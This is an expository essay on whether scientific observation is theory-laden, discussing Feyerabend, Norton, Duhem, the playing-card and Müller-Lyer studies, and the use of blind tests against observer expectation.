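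Feyerabend's own comparison with instruments suggests another way out. Whatever two physicists mean by "seven", each can use a theory to predict whether a trained observer will say "seven" when looking at a certain dial. If one predicts "seven" and the other "nine", they can listen to the observer. They could then test their theories against each other without agreeing on what the words mean, but they would still share a fact about what the observer said.

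### The tower argument

*Against Method* contains Feyerabend's best-known example of a theory hidden in an observation. Opponents of Copernicus argued that if you drop a stone from a tower, you can see that it falls straight down and lands at the foot. If the earth were turning, the tower would move east while the stone fell. A stone takes about three seconds to fall 45 metres, and in that time a tower in northern Italy would move about a kilometre. The stone should therefore land about a kilometre west of the tower. It doesn't, so they concluded that the earth is not turning.

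Galileo agreed that the stone appears to fall straight down, and said he had never seen a stone do anything else, but he questioned what this appearance shows. To people walking along a street at night, the moon seems to glide over the roofs beside them, like a cat running along the tiles. They do not conclude that the moon is following them, because they know not to accept the first description that comes to mind.

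Feyerabend called such automatic descriptions natural interpretations, meaning ideas so closely tied to an observation that people need a special effort to notice them. The tower argument works only if "the stone falls straight down" describes the stone's real motion through space, because it then contradicts Copernicus's theory, which implies that the stone also moves sideways as it falls. But people can see only that the stone stays close to the tower wall. To infer its real motion from this, they have to assume that they see all of its motion. Feyerabend thought that most people in the seventeenth century made this assumption without stating it.

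Galileo replaced it with the principle that people notice only motion they do not share, which he supported with examples from ships. Suppose an artist on a ship draws pictures from Venice to Alexandretta, in Syria. The tip of the pen traces a long, slightly wavering arc through space, but the paper shows only landscapes and animals, because the paper, the pen and the artist all share the ship's motion. Similarly, a passenger who stares at a point on the sail yard does not have to move their eyes to follow it, however fast the ship is going. If the tower, the stone and the observer all share the earth's motion, the observer will see only the stone's fall.

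This explains why nobody would see the sideways motion, but not why the falling stone should keep up with the tower. Aristotelians thought that a body comes to rest when nothing pushes it, so the tower ought to leave the stone behind. Galileo proposed instead that a body moving without friction around the centre of the earth will keep circling at the same rate forever. With both replacements, a stone dropped on a turning earth lands at the foot of the tower, just as it would on an earth at rest, and the observation no longer counts against Copernicus.

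Feyerabend thought Galileo did not establish either principle by experiment. In Galileo's dialogue, the Aristotelian asks whether his opponent has made even one test, and the opponent answers that he is sure of the result without any. Galileo presents the new principles as things everyone already knows and needs only to be reminded of. Feyerabend called this propaganda, though he approved of it. He thought Galileo had invented a new way of describing experience and hidden how new it was.

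Feyerabend concluded that people cannot find their natural interpretations by inspecting their observation reports one at a time, because they use the same interpretations to do the inspecting. They need something external to compare those interpretations with, so he advised them to take a theory that contradicts the accepted facts, suppose that it is true, and ask what would have to change to remove the contradiction. Copernicus's theory served this purpose in the tower argument. If astronomers had discarded it as soon as it conflicted with the observed fall of stones, nobody would have had a reason to look for the mistake.

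That argument gives good reason to be patient with a theory that seems to conflict with observation, but it does little to show that rival theories share no observations. Galileo says outright that everyone agrees about the appearance, which is that the stone stays near the wall and lands at its foot. Feyerabend said that he treated sensations as independent of language only to simplify the discussion, and that he doubted whether they really are. But he gave no reason to think that an Aristotelian and a Copernican would disagree about where the stone landed. They could also agree on the result of a test of Galileo's law of motion, since anyone can drop a stone from the mast of a moving ship and see whether it lands at the foot of the mast or behind it.

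### Brownian motion

Feyerabend's second major example is about evidence that scientists could not have recognized without a rival theory. In its original form, the second law of thermodynamics implies that no machine can keep turning heat into work if it draws the heat from surroundings at a single temperature. The law therefore rules out a ship that runs its engines on heat from the sea, even though the ship would not create any energy. Physicists call such a machine a perpetual motion machine of the second kind.

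If you look through a microscope at tiny grains suspended in water, you will see them jiggle without stopping. According to the kinetic theory, heat is the motion of molecules, and the grains move because molecules hit them unevenly. A moving grain does work against the resistance of the water, and the energy for this comes from the water's heat. So each grain is a minute perpetual motion machine of the second kind, and the second law of thermodynamics, in its original form, is false.

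Feyerabend argued that some facts relevant to a theory become available only when someone has thought of an alternative, and he gave Brownian motion as an example. Many people assume that such facts are available either way, an assumption he called the autonomy principle in his later work. If physicists had known only the original theory of heat, they would have had to make two measurements to show that a grain violated the second law. They would have had to follow the grain's exact path to calculate its changes in energy and the work it did against the water. They would also have had to measure the heat that left the water, to show that the two amounts matched. Neither measurement was possible. At room temperature a grain's average energy of motion is about 6 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Taking that much heat from a cube of water a thousandth of a millimetre across would cool it by between one and two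 billionths of a degree.

Einstein avoided the problem in 1905 by using the kinetic theory to predict how far a grain moves in a given time, rather than its speed at any moment. He calculated that the average squared distance along one direction is 2*Dt*, where *t* is the time and *D* = *kT*/6π*ηa*. Here *T* is the temperature, *η* is the viscosity of the liquid, *a* is the radius of the grain and *k* is a constant that links temperature to the energy of molecules. For a grain a thousandth of a millimetre wide in water, the typical distance is about 0.9 thousandths of a millimetre after one second and only twice that after four seconds. An observer can check this with a microscope and a clock.

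Einstein said in advance that if the predicted motion occurred, classical thermodynamics could not be exactly true of bodies large enough to see under a microscope, and that if it did not occur, this would be strong evidence against the kinetic theory. Between 1908 and 1911 the French physicist Jean Perrin confirmed the predictions. According to Sirtes and Oberheim, earlier experiments by Louis Georges Gouy had convinced only those who already believed in atoms, and the energeticists, who thought that matter was continuous, remained unconvinced until Perrin's results. Even Wilhelm Ostwald, a leading energeticist, then accepted that classical thermodynamics had only limited validity.

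People had observed the jiggling long before Einstein predicted it, though he later recalled that he had not known this at the time. But physicists lacked a way to show that it mattered for the second law. Feyerabend did not know whether anyone would have suspected the connection without the kinetic theory, though he guessed that they would have treated the motion as an oddity. He was certain that they could not have proved the connection.

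### Why keep many theories in play?

If some of the evidence against a theory can be found only with the help of a rival, scientists should not wait until the theory is in trouble to develop rivals. The theory may look trouble-free because nobody has developed a rival to it. Feyerabend disagreed on this point with Kuhn, who thought that scientists discover a paradigm's failures by working within it and need alternatives only in a crisis.

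The rule that Feyerabend called the consistency condition requires new hypotheses to agree with theories that scientists already accept. Newton's theory of gravity would have failed this test. Galileo's law says that falling bodies accelerate at a constant rate, whereas Newton's theory implies that the acceleration is slightly smaller higher up, by about 0.003 per cent at 100 metres. No one at the time could have measured the difference, so the same observations supported both. Rejecting Newton's theory for contradicting Galileo's law would have meant preferring the older theory just because it was older. Feyerabend worried that physicists of his own day were protecting quantum mechanics in this way.

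Feyerabend came to value alternative theories for more than their use in tests. Tambolo's *A tale of three theories* (2015) shows that from 1965 he described knowledge as an "ever-increasing ocean of alternatives" that do not converge on the truth. The Brownian-motion argument does not support this view. Physicists used the kinetic theory to discover that the original second law was false, then restricted the law to large systems. They had no reason to keep the unrestricted version as an equal competitor.

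Some critics have also rejected the argument itself. In *Feyerabend, Brownian Motion, and the Hiddenness of Refuting Facts* (1977), Laymon argued that physicists did not need an alternative theory to justify descriptions of Brownian motion that directly refute thermodynamics, and did not think they needed one. He allowed that a successful rival can make such a description more credible. Couvalis took Feyerabend's side in *Feyerabend and Laymon on Brownian Motion* (1988), arguing that nobody had refuted the second law before the kinetic theory's predictions were confirmed, and that nobody could have without confirming the remarkable predictions of some rival.

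Much of this dispute depends on how much evidence a refutation requires. Gouy's experiments gave physicists a reason to doubt the second law, and arguably a reasonable person should have doubted it. But the energeticists could still suppose some unnoticed source of energy was moving the grains. Einstein's calculation made that explanation much harder to believe, because a stray current or vibration would be very unlikely to produce the distances he predicted. This seems enough to support a modest version of Feyerabend's claim, that a rival theory can show scientists what to measure and can turn a puzzling fact into strong evidence.

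The stronger claim that scientists never reject a theory until they have another to replace it is false. Kline (1988), in *On The Intertheoretic Competition Hypothesis*, attributes this claim mainly to Kuhn and argues against it, noting that Feyerabend did not say it always holds. In one of Kline's examples, David Brewster thought that gases in the sun's atmosphere absorbed the light missing from the dark lines in the sun's spectrum. James Forbes reasoned that light from the edge of the sun passes through more of this atmosphere and should have more and broader lines, but he found no difference during an eclipse in 1836. Brewster repeated the work and gave up his explanation, although nobody had a better one. Kline treats this as the rejection of a hypothesis, which even Kuhn could accept. His example of a rejected theory is the kinetic theory, which James Clerk Maxwell judged to be beyond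 repair because it gave the wrong values for how much heat some gases absorb as they warm up.

These cases show that scientists can reject an idea without a replacement, but they also show the danger of doing so. The dark lines do come from absorption in the sun's atmosphere, and the kinetic theory survived to explain Brownian motion. In both cases the predictions failed because other assumptions used to derive them were wrong. Feyerabend would have advised the scientists to keep working on the ideas.

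Brownian motion also poses a problem for Feyerabend, because it was supposed to be a case of incommensurable theories. Atomists and energeticists disagreed about what heat, entropy and matter were. Yet both could look through a microscope and record where a grain was every few seconds, and the records persuaded people on both sides. Sirtes and Oberheim accept that this was a crucial experiment between incommensurable theories. If they are right, Feyerabend was wrong to say in 1965 that incommensurability makes crucial experiments impossible.

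### Norton's reply

Norton explains how such experiments are possible with a method he calls winding back, in which scientists return to an earlier stage of the process that produced the evidence, one they can describe without either theory. In *The Terminal Obsession* he argues that theory consists of many separate terms that scientists can remove as needed, and that Feyerabend was wrong to treat it as a single whole that affects everything.

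Feyerabend used relativity as an example. He argued that ordinary language about physical things does not fit Einstein's account of space and time, so evidence stated in that language could lead at most to Lorentz's ether theory. Norton answers that Einstein reached his theory from just such evidence. One of the two results Einstein found most important came from an experiment on light in moving water, which Hippolyte Fizeau reported in 1851.

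Light travels more slowly in water than in empty space. If *c* is its speed in empty space and *n* is the refractive index of water, which measures how strongly water bends light, then its speed in still water is *c*/*n*. With *n* = 1.33, this is about 225,000 kilometres per second. Fizeau found that when water flows in the direction of the light, the light gains only the fraction 1 − 1/*n*² of the water's speed. For water this fraction is about 0.43, so if the water flows at 7 metres per second, the light gains about 3 metres per second rather than the full 7.

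Such a small change was too small to time directly, so Fizeau sent one beam of light with the current and another against it, then combined them to produce a pattern of bright and dark bands called fringes. If one beam arrives slightly later, the fringes move. For green light passing through three metres of water flowing at 7 metres per second, a gain of 3 metres per second moves the fringes from their still-water position by about a fifth of the distance between them. If the light gained the full 7 metres per second, they would move by almost half the distance between them, and if it gained nothing, they would not move.

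Fizeau explained the result with a hypothesis of Augustin Fresnel's, that moving water drags the ether along at a fraction of its own speed. Einstein's theory has no ether, but it has a new rule for combining speeds. Instead of adding *c*/*n* and *v*, where *v* is the speed of the water, the physicist calculates

(*c*/*n* + *v*) / (1 + *v*/*nc*).

When *v* is much smaller than *c*, this is very nearly *c*/*n* + *v*(1 − 1/*n*²), which is Fresnel's formula. At 7 metres per second the two results differ by about 50 billionths of a metre per second. Physicists measure the refractive index by bending light, the speed of the water by timing how much flows out, and the effect on the light by the movement of the fringes. They don't need to believe or disbelieve in the ether to make these measurements, so Lorentz and Einstein could both use the result.

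The other result important to Einstein was stellar aberration, a small yearly shift in the stars' apparent positions, which James Bradley reported in 1729. The shift depends on the ratio of the earth's speed to the speed of light, about 1 to 10,000. Feyerabend could object that Bradley and Einstein meant different things by "speed". Norton replies that this difference would change the predicted shift only by an amount that depends on the square of this ratio, about one part in a hundred million, which is too small to observe.

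These examples refute the claim that the two theories had no evidence in common, but they don't show that the shared evidence was enough to choose between them. Fizeau's result fits both theories equally well, so by itself it could not be the crucial experiment that Feyerabend said was impossible. It did rule out other ideas, such as an ether that moves at the full speed of the water. According to Norton, it helped Einstein because he combined it with the principle of relativity, for which he had other evidence. Together, the result and the principle imply that observers in relative motion disagree about which events happen at the same time.

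Dayton Miller's repetition of the Michelson-Morley experiment is a better example of a potentially crucial experiment, although its result turned out to be mistaken. In 1926 Miller reported that he had detected the earth's motion through the ether. Supporters and opponents of relativity agreed that the result, if correct, would favour the ether. Both could describe it as a movement of interference fringes that varied with the time of day, which Einstein's theory did not allow. Einstein suspected that temperature differences across the apparatus had caused it. The two sides could disagree about whether to trust the result because they understood it in the same way.

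### How far back can scientists go?

Norton admits that scientists can't wind back if the records are missing. Nora Mills Boyd, another philosopher of science, proposes that evidence should include the earler data and information about how scientists collected and processed them, as well as the final result. Boyd calls such evidence enriched. Later scientists who reject one of the steps can then go back to the data and process them differently. A notebook that said only "light gains 3 metres per second" would be of little use to someone who doubted Fizeau's optics. If it also gave the positions of the fringes, the length of the tubes and the volume of water, the doubter could redo the calculation.

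Someone could reasonably doubt that light travels at *c*/*n* in water, because that statement comes from the wave theory of light. Newton thought that light consisted of particles, and on his theory it should travel faster in water than in air. Lorentz and Einstein could take the wave account for granted here, but a follower of Newton would have to go back to describing the movement of the bright and dark bands. That description would still assume that the clock was reliable and that the water was flowing at the speed Fizeau had calculated. Someone might have reasons to question those assumptions too, and would then need another description.

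Evidence that is neutral between two theories may not be neutral when either is compared with a third, and it always depends on some theory. Norton accepts that this is probably true, but he doesn't think it prevents scientists from choosing between two particular theories.

However, they can wind back only if they know which assumption is causing the trouble. This was easy in the dispute between Lorentz and Einstein, since everyone knew that the ether was in question. It was harder in the tower argument, because before Galileo, someone who reported that a stone had fallen straight down would not have thought that the report contained a theory, and so would have seen no need for a more neutral report. Feyerabend's advice to work out the consequences of a theory that seems to contradict the facts is most useful in cases like this, where people have not yet noticed the assumption they disagree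 about.

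## Do people's beliefs change what they perceive?

Psychologists have tried to test claims like those Hanson and Kuhn made about visual experience, but this is difficult because they have to rely on what people say and do. Someone who expects a black spade and reports one may have seen a black spade, or may have seen a dark blur and made a sensible guess. Psychologists and philosophers use the term cognitive penetration for a direct effect of beliefs or desires on perception itself. The term excludes cases in which a belief only changes where people look, what they conclude or what they remember.

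### The playing-card experiment

The best-known attempt to test whether beliefs change perception is the card experiment that Kuhn cited. In *On the Perception of Incongruity*, Bruner and Postman (1949) used a tachistoscope, a device that displays a picture for a brief, precisely controlled time, to show each of 28 students five playing cards. Between one and four of the five cards had the wrong colour, such as a red six of spades or a black four of hearts. The students saw each card three times for 10 milliseconds, then three times for 30, and so on up to one second if necessary. After each exposure they reported everything they had seen or thought they had seen. Bruner and Postman counted a card as recognized when a student described it correctly twice in a row.

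On average, the students recognized normal cards at 28 milliseconds and altered cards at 114. They recognized every normal card by 350 milliseconds, but failed to recognize about one in ten altered cards even at a full second. Students whose first card was altered needed 360 milliseconds to recognize it, while those who had already seen two or three altered cards needed only 84. Getting used to the device does not fully explain this improvement, because students who had practised only on normal cards needed 420 milliseconds to recognize an altered one.

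In the most common reaction to the altered cards, which Bruner and Postman called dominance, a student reported a normal card, for example by calling a red six of spades a black six of spades or a six of hearts. All but one of the students did this at some point, and one called the black three of hearts the three of spades 44 times in a row. In a compromise reaction, the student reported a colour between the real one and the expected one, such as purple or brown. Sixteen students experienced disruption, in which they became confused about things they could normally make out at that speed. One said, "I'm not even sure now what a spade looks like!"

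The fourth reaction was to recognize what was wrong, which sometimes happened gradually. Six students still misidentified the suit but complained that the symbols were in the wrong position. They were partly right. In the top half of a card, hearts point down and spades point up, so a student who took black hearts for spades would think they were upside down.

### Seeing or guessing?

Dominance reactions could easily be guesses. Suppose a student can tell that a card is a red six but can't make out the suit. The sensible guess is hearts or diamonds, which will be right about half the time if the card is normal and never if it is a red spade. The student would then seem to recognize normal cards sooner, even if they saw normal and altered cards equally well.

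Compromise reactions are better evidence of an effect on perception, because nobody would guess that a playing card was purple. But Bruner and Postman could not get a company to print the altered cards, so they painted them, and their red was muddier than that of real cards. Kempen, Hermans and colleagues repeated the experiment with cards printed in the proper colours (*The word-frequency effect and incongruity perception*, 1969). They found as many dominance and disruption reactions as before, but no compromise reactions. They suspected that students who had reported brownish-red spades in 1949 were accurately describing the paint.

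That is probably not the whole explanation. Bruner and Postman had painted the normal red cards the same way, and only 15 per cent of the students gave compromise reactions to them, compared with 50 per cent for the altered red cards. Perhaps the students' expectations mattered, but only because the colour was hard to judge.

Kempen and colleagues also ran an experiment that shows how to reduce the influence of guessing. They taught students nonsense syllables, showing some syllables 25 times and others only twice, and then flashed them on a screen. Students who had to name the syllable needed a flash of about 27 milliseconds if they had seen it twice before and 11 if they had seen it 25 times. Another group heard a syllable, saw four in succession and had to say which of the four matched. A tendency to guess familiar syllables would not help with this task, and these students needed about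 7 milliseconds however familiar the syllable was. The tasks are not quite equivalent, since a student could pick out the right syllable after seeing just one of its letters. Still, familiarity seems to have affected the students' guesses much more than how well they saw the syllables.

FORRT's *On the Perception of Incongruity*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one later re-examination of the card experiment, by Horner and Tung in 2011, and reports its outcome as mixed. Horner and Tung thought their findings did not fit the idea that people resist seeing incongruous things. The original experiment is good evidence that expectations influence what people report after a brief glimpse, but weak evidence that they change what people experience. It also may not apply to astronomers and chemists, who can usually look for longer than a tenth of a second.

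### Fodor, Churchland and the persistence of illusions

In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines have the same length, but one ends in ordinary arrowheads and the other in arrowheads that point inwards. The second line looks longer. A common explanation is that the visual system interprets the drawings as corners of solid objects, with the second line as the more distant edge. A more distant edge has to be longer to produce an image of the same size. If this is right, vision relies on assumptions about the world. But people who know the lines are equal still see the second as longer.

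The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought this showed that psychologists had confused two questions. In *Observation Reconsidered*, Fodor (1984) agreed that perception involves inference, but denied that these inferences can draw on everything a person believes. He proposed that people perceive through modules, mental systems that can use only a limited stock of information. For example, people can understand a sentence about Winnie-the-Pooh in the middle of a philosophy lecture, even though they have no reason to expect one. Fodor pointed out that this is useful, because an animal that perceived only what it expected would be in danger whenever its expectations were wrong.

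Fodor's claim was only about how things look; he accepted that people use all their knowledge when deciding what to believe. He thought this claim was enough to explain how scientists with different theories can agree about the result of an experiment, and how they can notice that their own predictions have failed.

In *Perceptual Plasticity and Theoretical Neutrality*, Churchland (1988) replied that modules would only guarantee that everyone had the same prejudices. If the assumptions built into human vision are false, it doesn't help that people can't change them. Fodor (1988) answered that people could still discover and correct their perceptual biases by using observations that those biases don't affect. For example, someone can check the Müller-Lyer lines with a ruler.

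Fodor and Churchland used different standards of neutrality. Churchland counted an observation as neutral only if its truth did not depend on any general assumption about the world. Fodor's modules could still provide observations that meet Norton's weaker standard, which requires an observation to be neutral only about the dispute in question.

Churchland also argued that people can control how things look by changing their assumptions. One of his examples uses a folded card of a single colour, standing upright like a birthday card, with one inside face slightly in shadow. Both faces look the same colour at first. If you close one eye and imagine that the fold is the part nearest to you, the card can seem to turn inside out. When it does, the shadow looks like a difference in the colour of the card itself. Churchland thought that people switch ambiguous figures such as Hanson's cube in the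 same way.

More recent experiments, cited in Firestone and Scholl's *Cognition does not affect perception* (2016), suggest instead that the cube flips when people shift their attention from one corner to another, because surfaces tend to look closer when people attend to them. On this account, deciding to see the cube differently works only because it leads people to attend to a different part of it.

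Churchland also argued that training can change perception even when a moment's thought cannot. His main evidence was that people wearing inverting goggles, which Kuhn had also discussed, adapt to them after about a week of moving around. He suggested that the Müller-Lyer illusion is itself a product of experience, so people raised in a very different environment might not see it. Fodor had already conceded that experience affects some modules, since children in China grow up understanding Chinese. But he denied that just any kind of learning could do this, again using the apparent motion of the sun as his example.

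In the 1960s Marshall Segall, Donald Campbell and Melville Herskovits compared people from many societies and reported that the illusion hardly affected San foragers in southern Africa. A popular explanation was that people learn to see it by growing up among buildings with square corners. Dorsa Amir and Chaz Firestone reviewed the evidence in 2025 and rejected this explanation, pointing out that the illusion also affects some other animals and children born blind who have only just gained their sight. Even if the explanation were right, it would offer little support for Hanson or Kuhn, because growing up among square buildings is very different from accepting a theory in physics.

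### How to tell perception from everything else

Firestone and Scholl counted more than 175 papers published since 1995 reporting that people's thoughts, desires or abilities affect what they see. They argued that none provides compelling evidence of cognitive penetration, and proposed six checks for future experiments.

One check is named after the painter El Greco, whose human figures are oddly elongated. An eye defect that made the world look stretched can't explain the figures, as some people used to think, because his canvas would have looked stretched too and the two distortions would have cancelled out in the painting. Firestone and Scholl applied the same reasoning to a report that a room looks darker to people who have just been thinking about something unethical they did. In the original experiment, people rated the brightness of the room with a number. Firestone and Scholl asked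 participants to choose a matching grey patch instead. If everything looked darker, the patches would too, so the effect should have disappeared. It remained, so it was not an effect on how bright things looked.

Experimenters also need to separate perception from judgement. People tend to say a target is further away after throwing a heavy ball at it than after throwing a light one. When researchers asked some people how far away the target looked and others how far away they felt it was, taking everything into account, only the second group showed the effect. A similar problem arises when people guess what the experimenter wants. In one experiment, people wearing a heavy backpack judged hills to be steeper. The effect disappeared when researchers told them the backpack held monitoring equipment, which gave them a reason for wearing it that had nothing to do with the hills.

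Sometimes an apparent effect of belief on perception comes from the pictures used in the experiment. In a well-known experiment, a Black face looked darker than a white face although the two photographs had the same average brightness. Firestone and Scholl blurred the photographs until most viewers thought the two people were of the same race. Those viewers still judged the blurred Black face to be darker, so differences in shading could explain the original result.

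An effect of memory can also be mistaken for better eyesight. After a glimpse of about a twentieth of a second, people are better at identifying words connected with morality, such as "illegal", than other words, such as "limited". The original researchers concluded that moral words are easier to see. But Firestone and Scholl got the same result with words for clothing. Reading a word brings related words to mind, which makes them easier to recognize whether or not they are easier to see.

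The last check, for attention, is the most controversial. Firestone and Scholl compare many shifts of attention to moving one's eyes or turning off the light, which change what a person sees without changing how vision works. The journal published 34 commentaries on *Cognition does not affect perception* (2016). In one, the psychologist Gary Lupyan agreed that some of the experiments were flawed but thought it was wrong to explain an effect away by attributing it to attention or memory. *Perception, As You Make It* (Vinson, Abney and colleagues, 2017) objected that Firestone and Scholl treated vision as if it worked independently of its context.

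The critics have a point about attention. If someone's theory leads them to concentrate on one feature of a scene, and this makes the feature look larger or clearer, the theory has indirectly changed what they see. Whether this counts as cognitive penetration depends partly on how the term is defined. Firestone and Scholl are more convincing about the individual experiments, where they show that many of the reported effects have ordinary explanations, though this does not prove that beliefs never affect perception directly.

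The effects of attention matter to scientists whatever we call them. In *The Theory-Ladenness of Observation* (2001), Brewer and Lambert describe how James Christy discovered Pluto's moon Charon in 1978. Christy noticed a fuzzy patch on some photographs of Pluto, then found it in other positions on older ones. He had already examined many of the older photographs carefully to calculate Pluto's orbit, but he had not been looking for a moon.

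### Why expectations matter most when the signal is weak

Brewer and Lambert also describe an experiment by Gunstone and White, in which first-year students watched an iron ball and a plastic ball fall and wrote down what they saw. Those who had expected the iron ball to fall faster were more likely to report that it had.

We can model this by supposing that people combine their expectations with the evidence of their senses, giving more weight to whichever is more precise. Imagine a student who expects the iron ball to land 100 milliseconds before the plastic one, with a standard deviation of 50 milliseconds to represent the student's uncertainty. In fact the balls land together, and the signal from the student's eyes indicates a gap of zero, also with a standard deviation of 50 milliseconds. The precision of each is 1 divided by the square of its standard deviation. If both uncertainties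 follow a bell curve, the best estimate of the gap is

(*p*ₑ × 100 + *p*ₛ × 0) / (*p*ₑ + *p*ₛ),

where *p*ₑ is the precision of the expectation and *p*ₛ is the precision of the signal. Here the two are equal, so the estimate is 50 milliseconds, halfway between the expectation and the signal.

If a much better view reduces the standard deviation of the signal to 10 milliseconds, the signal is 25 times as precise as the student's expectation, and the estimate drops to about 4 milliseconds. If a poor view raises the standard deviation to 100 milliseconds, the signal is only a quarter as precise as the expectation, and the estimate is 80 milliseconds. The expectation is the same in all three cases, but it influences the estimate far more when the signal is less precise.

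This is Bayesian inference, a standard way of updating a prior expectation with new evidence, and many psychologists think the brain does something similar. It is often a good strategy. When the expectation and the signal are equally precise, combining them reduces the standard deviation from 50 milliseconds to about 35, so if the expectation is well founded, the estimate will usually be better than one based on the signal alone. But the student would be wrong to present the 50-millisecond gap as new evidence that heavier balls fall faster, because the gap came entirely from the expectation. Averaging the reports of a hundred students who share the expectation would not help, because the expectation would bias all the reports in the same direction.

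Neither the calculation nor the experiment with the falling balls shows whether the student actually sees a gap or sees something unclear and settles on a compromise when writing it down. The expectations used in vision also don't have to be the person's own beliefs. Someone who has measured the Müller-Lyer lines is almost certain that they are equal, but still sees them as unequal. If the visual system used that belief, the belief's high precision should make the illusion disappear. So perception could be Bayesian inference and still take place inside Fodor's modules.

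Brewer and Lambert think Fodor was right about the illusion but wrong to conclude that theories do not affect perception. Their best evidence comes from a drawing that people can see as either a young woman or an old one. Almost everyone who had first seen an unambiguous picture of one of the women saw that woman in the drawing. Brewer and Lambert conclude that theories strongly influence perception only when what people are looking at is ambiguous, degraded or difficult to judge. A physicist's theory is unlikely to change how they read a needle that clearly points to 10.

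The history of astronomy offers some support for this. After Galileo drew Saturn with a moon on each side, astronomers with weak telescopes spent some fifty years drawing it with moons or handles, and none of them drew a ring. But the new star of 1572 was so bright that Tycho Brahe saw it even though Aristotle's theory implied that there could not be one. This is only partly reassuring, since scientists often work with signals that their instruments can barely detect.

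### Splashes, flashes and blind tests

The English physicist Arthur Worthington spent years studying the splashes made by falling drops. He let a drop fall in the dark, lit it with a spark at a chosen moment and drew what he saw. He changed the timing of the spark from one drop to the next to build up a sequence of drawings, which showed symmetrical shapes. In 1894 he photographed splashes and found that many were lopsided.

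When Worthington went back to his original drawings, he found many irregular splashes among them. He had seen and drawn at least these irregularities correctly, but his belief in symmetry had affected which drawings he published. He had left the irregular ones out because no two were irregular in the same way, and he had taken the irregularities for accidents. He said that an observer's mind becomes filled with an ideal splash, which he called an "Auto-Splash". Photography made the irregularities harder to dismiss, though he could still have published only the most symmetrical photographs.

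In the 1920s, Hans Pettersson's laboratory in Vienna and Ernest Rutherford's in Cambridge disagreed about which chemical elements would break up when bombarded with particles from a radioactive source. At both laboratories, assistants sat in the dark and counted the faint flashes that particles made when they hit a screen. Pettersson's assistants reported flashes from silicon and several other elements, but Rutherford's did not.

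Rutherford's colleague James Chadwick visited Vienna to investigate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he asked Pettersson's assistants to count flashes as usual while he secretly switched between the normal arrangement and one in which no particles could reach the screen. They reported flashes at nearly the same rate in both conditions, which discredited Pettersson's results. If Chadwick had watched the screen himself, he would only have added another observer with expectations of his own.

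Blinding means keeping observers ignorant of which condition they are observing. It works because people can't adjust their reports to fit a condition they can't identify. If the assistants' expectations lead them to report ten imaginary flashes a minute, they will report about ten in both conditions, and any real flashes will show up as a difference between the two counts. This is true whether the assistants experience the imaginary flashes or only guess that they were there, so scientists can guard against the effects of expectation without first settling the dispute between Fodor and Churchland.

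A similar test had earlier ended research on N-rays, a supposed new kind of radiation that the French physicist René Blondlot announced in 1903. Observers looked for N-rays by judging small changes in, for example, the activity of an electric spark. Brewer and Lambert report that about a hundred scientists published more than 300 papers on them. Then the American physicist Robert Wood visited Blondlot's laboratory and secretly interfered with the apparatus so that it could not produce N-rays, but the observers still reported detecting them.

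Expectations can also affect experiments that don't require anyone to judge a faint flash. Brewer and Lambert note that successive measurements of a physical constant tend to cluster until one result differs sharply, and then a new cluster forms. Physicists suspect that experimenters look harder for errors when their result disagrees with the accepted value, and stop looking when it agrees. Some research groups now prevent this by having a computer add a secret number to the result. They remove the number only after they finish checking the analysis. But this method, called blinding, does not correct a false assumption used to calibrate an instrument, because the assumption affects the readings whether or not anyone knows what to expect.

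## When is it circular to test a theory with data that assume it?

Claude Bernard, a French physiologist, advised experimenters to keep their theories out of the laboratory and record whatever happened. A physiologist who believes that the front roots of the spinal nerves control movement can do this by cutting one and seeing whether the animal loses movement without losing feeling. Duhem (1976), in *Physical Theory and Experiment*, a translated chapter of a book he published in 1906, objected that physicists can't follow this advice, because they need theories to adjust their instruments and interpret the readings. He saw no harm in relying on theories this way when someone only wants to apply physics, for example by measuring a battery's voltage to light a bulb. But he thought it made testing a theory much more complicated than people generally supposed.

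### Where to lay the blame

One of Duhem's examples was a dispute about polarized light, in which the vibrations have a fixed direction. Franz Neumann thought they were parallel to what physicists call the plane of polarization, and Otto Wiener tried to refute him. Wiener reasoned that if Neumann were right, a suitably polarized beam reflected from glass at 45 degrees should interfere with the incoming beam and produce bright and dark bands. No such bands appeared on his photographic plate, so he rejected Neumann's hypothesis. But Wiener had also assumed that the average kinetic energy of the vibrations determines how bright the light is. Poincaré pointed out that anyone who used the potential energy instead could accept Wiener's result and keep Neumann's hypothesis.

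Suppose the theory under test, *T*, and the auxiliary assumptions, *A*, together imply a prediction, *O*. If *O* is false, then *T* and *A* can't both be true, but logic alone doesn't settle which of them is false. Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor, who has to diagnose a patient from symptoms that affect the whole body, rather than to a watchmaker, who can take a watch apart and examine each piece.

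Duhem applied this even to Léon Foucault's discovery that light travels more slowly in water than in air, which many physicists thought had disproved Newton's particle theory of light. Newton's prediction also depended on assumptions about the forces that water exerts on the particles. Duhem thought that physicists could have built a particle theory that agreed with Foucault's result if they had considered it worth the effort.

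Earman and Salmon, in a textbook chapter on how evidence supports hypotheses, describe two cases in which astronomers faced this problem. When Uranus strayed from the orbit they calculated using Newton's mechanics, astronomers suggested that an unknown planet was pulling on it, and they soon found Neptune. They tried the same explanation for irregularities in Mercury's orbit, but there was no such planet. Einstein's general theory of relativity eventually explained Mercury's motion, so in this case the fault was in Newton's theory.

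Probabilities can explain why it was reasonable to suspect a missing planet first. Suppose an astronomer is 90 per cent confident in Newton's mechanics and 60 per cent confident that there are no unknown planets large enough to matter, and treats the two questions as independent. The calculated orbit turns out to be wrong. If this error was equally likely whether Newton's mechanics was false, such a planet existed, or both, the astronomer's confidence in Newton should fall only to about 78 per cent, while their confidence that there are no such planets should fall to 13 per cent. An astronomer who started out surer that there were no such planets than that Newton was right would have suspected Newton's mechanics first. As Duhem said, physicists who blame one hypothesis can be only as sure of their conclusion as they are of everything else they assumed.

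### The mercury thermometer

A test is compromised if one of its assumptions prevents the prediction from failing. This differs from Duhem's problem, which arises when a prediction does fail. Doboszewski and Elder (2025), in *How Theory-laden are Observations of Black Holes?*, call an argument inferentially circular only if the assumption it supports played a "constitutive" role in the measurement, because an assumption can be involved in an experiment without determining its result.

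Franklin imagined using a mercury thermometer to test whether substances expand when they get warmer. Suppose the substance is also mercury. When the experimenter heats a flask of mercury with the thermometer in it, the mercury in the flask expands, the thermometer reading goes up, and the experimenter concludes that mercury expands as its temperature rises. But if mercury shrank when heated, the mercury in the thermometer would shrink too. The reading would go down, and the experimenter would record that the mercury took up less room at a lower temperature, which also agrees with the hypothesis.

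Using the same thermometer to study other substances isn't circular in this way. Someone could use it to discover that water shrinks as it warms from 0 to about 4 degrees, which would refute the claim that all substances expand when heated. So an instrument that relies on one instance of a hypothesis can still provide evidence against the hypothesis as a whole.

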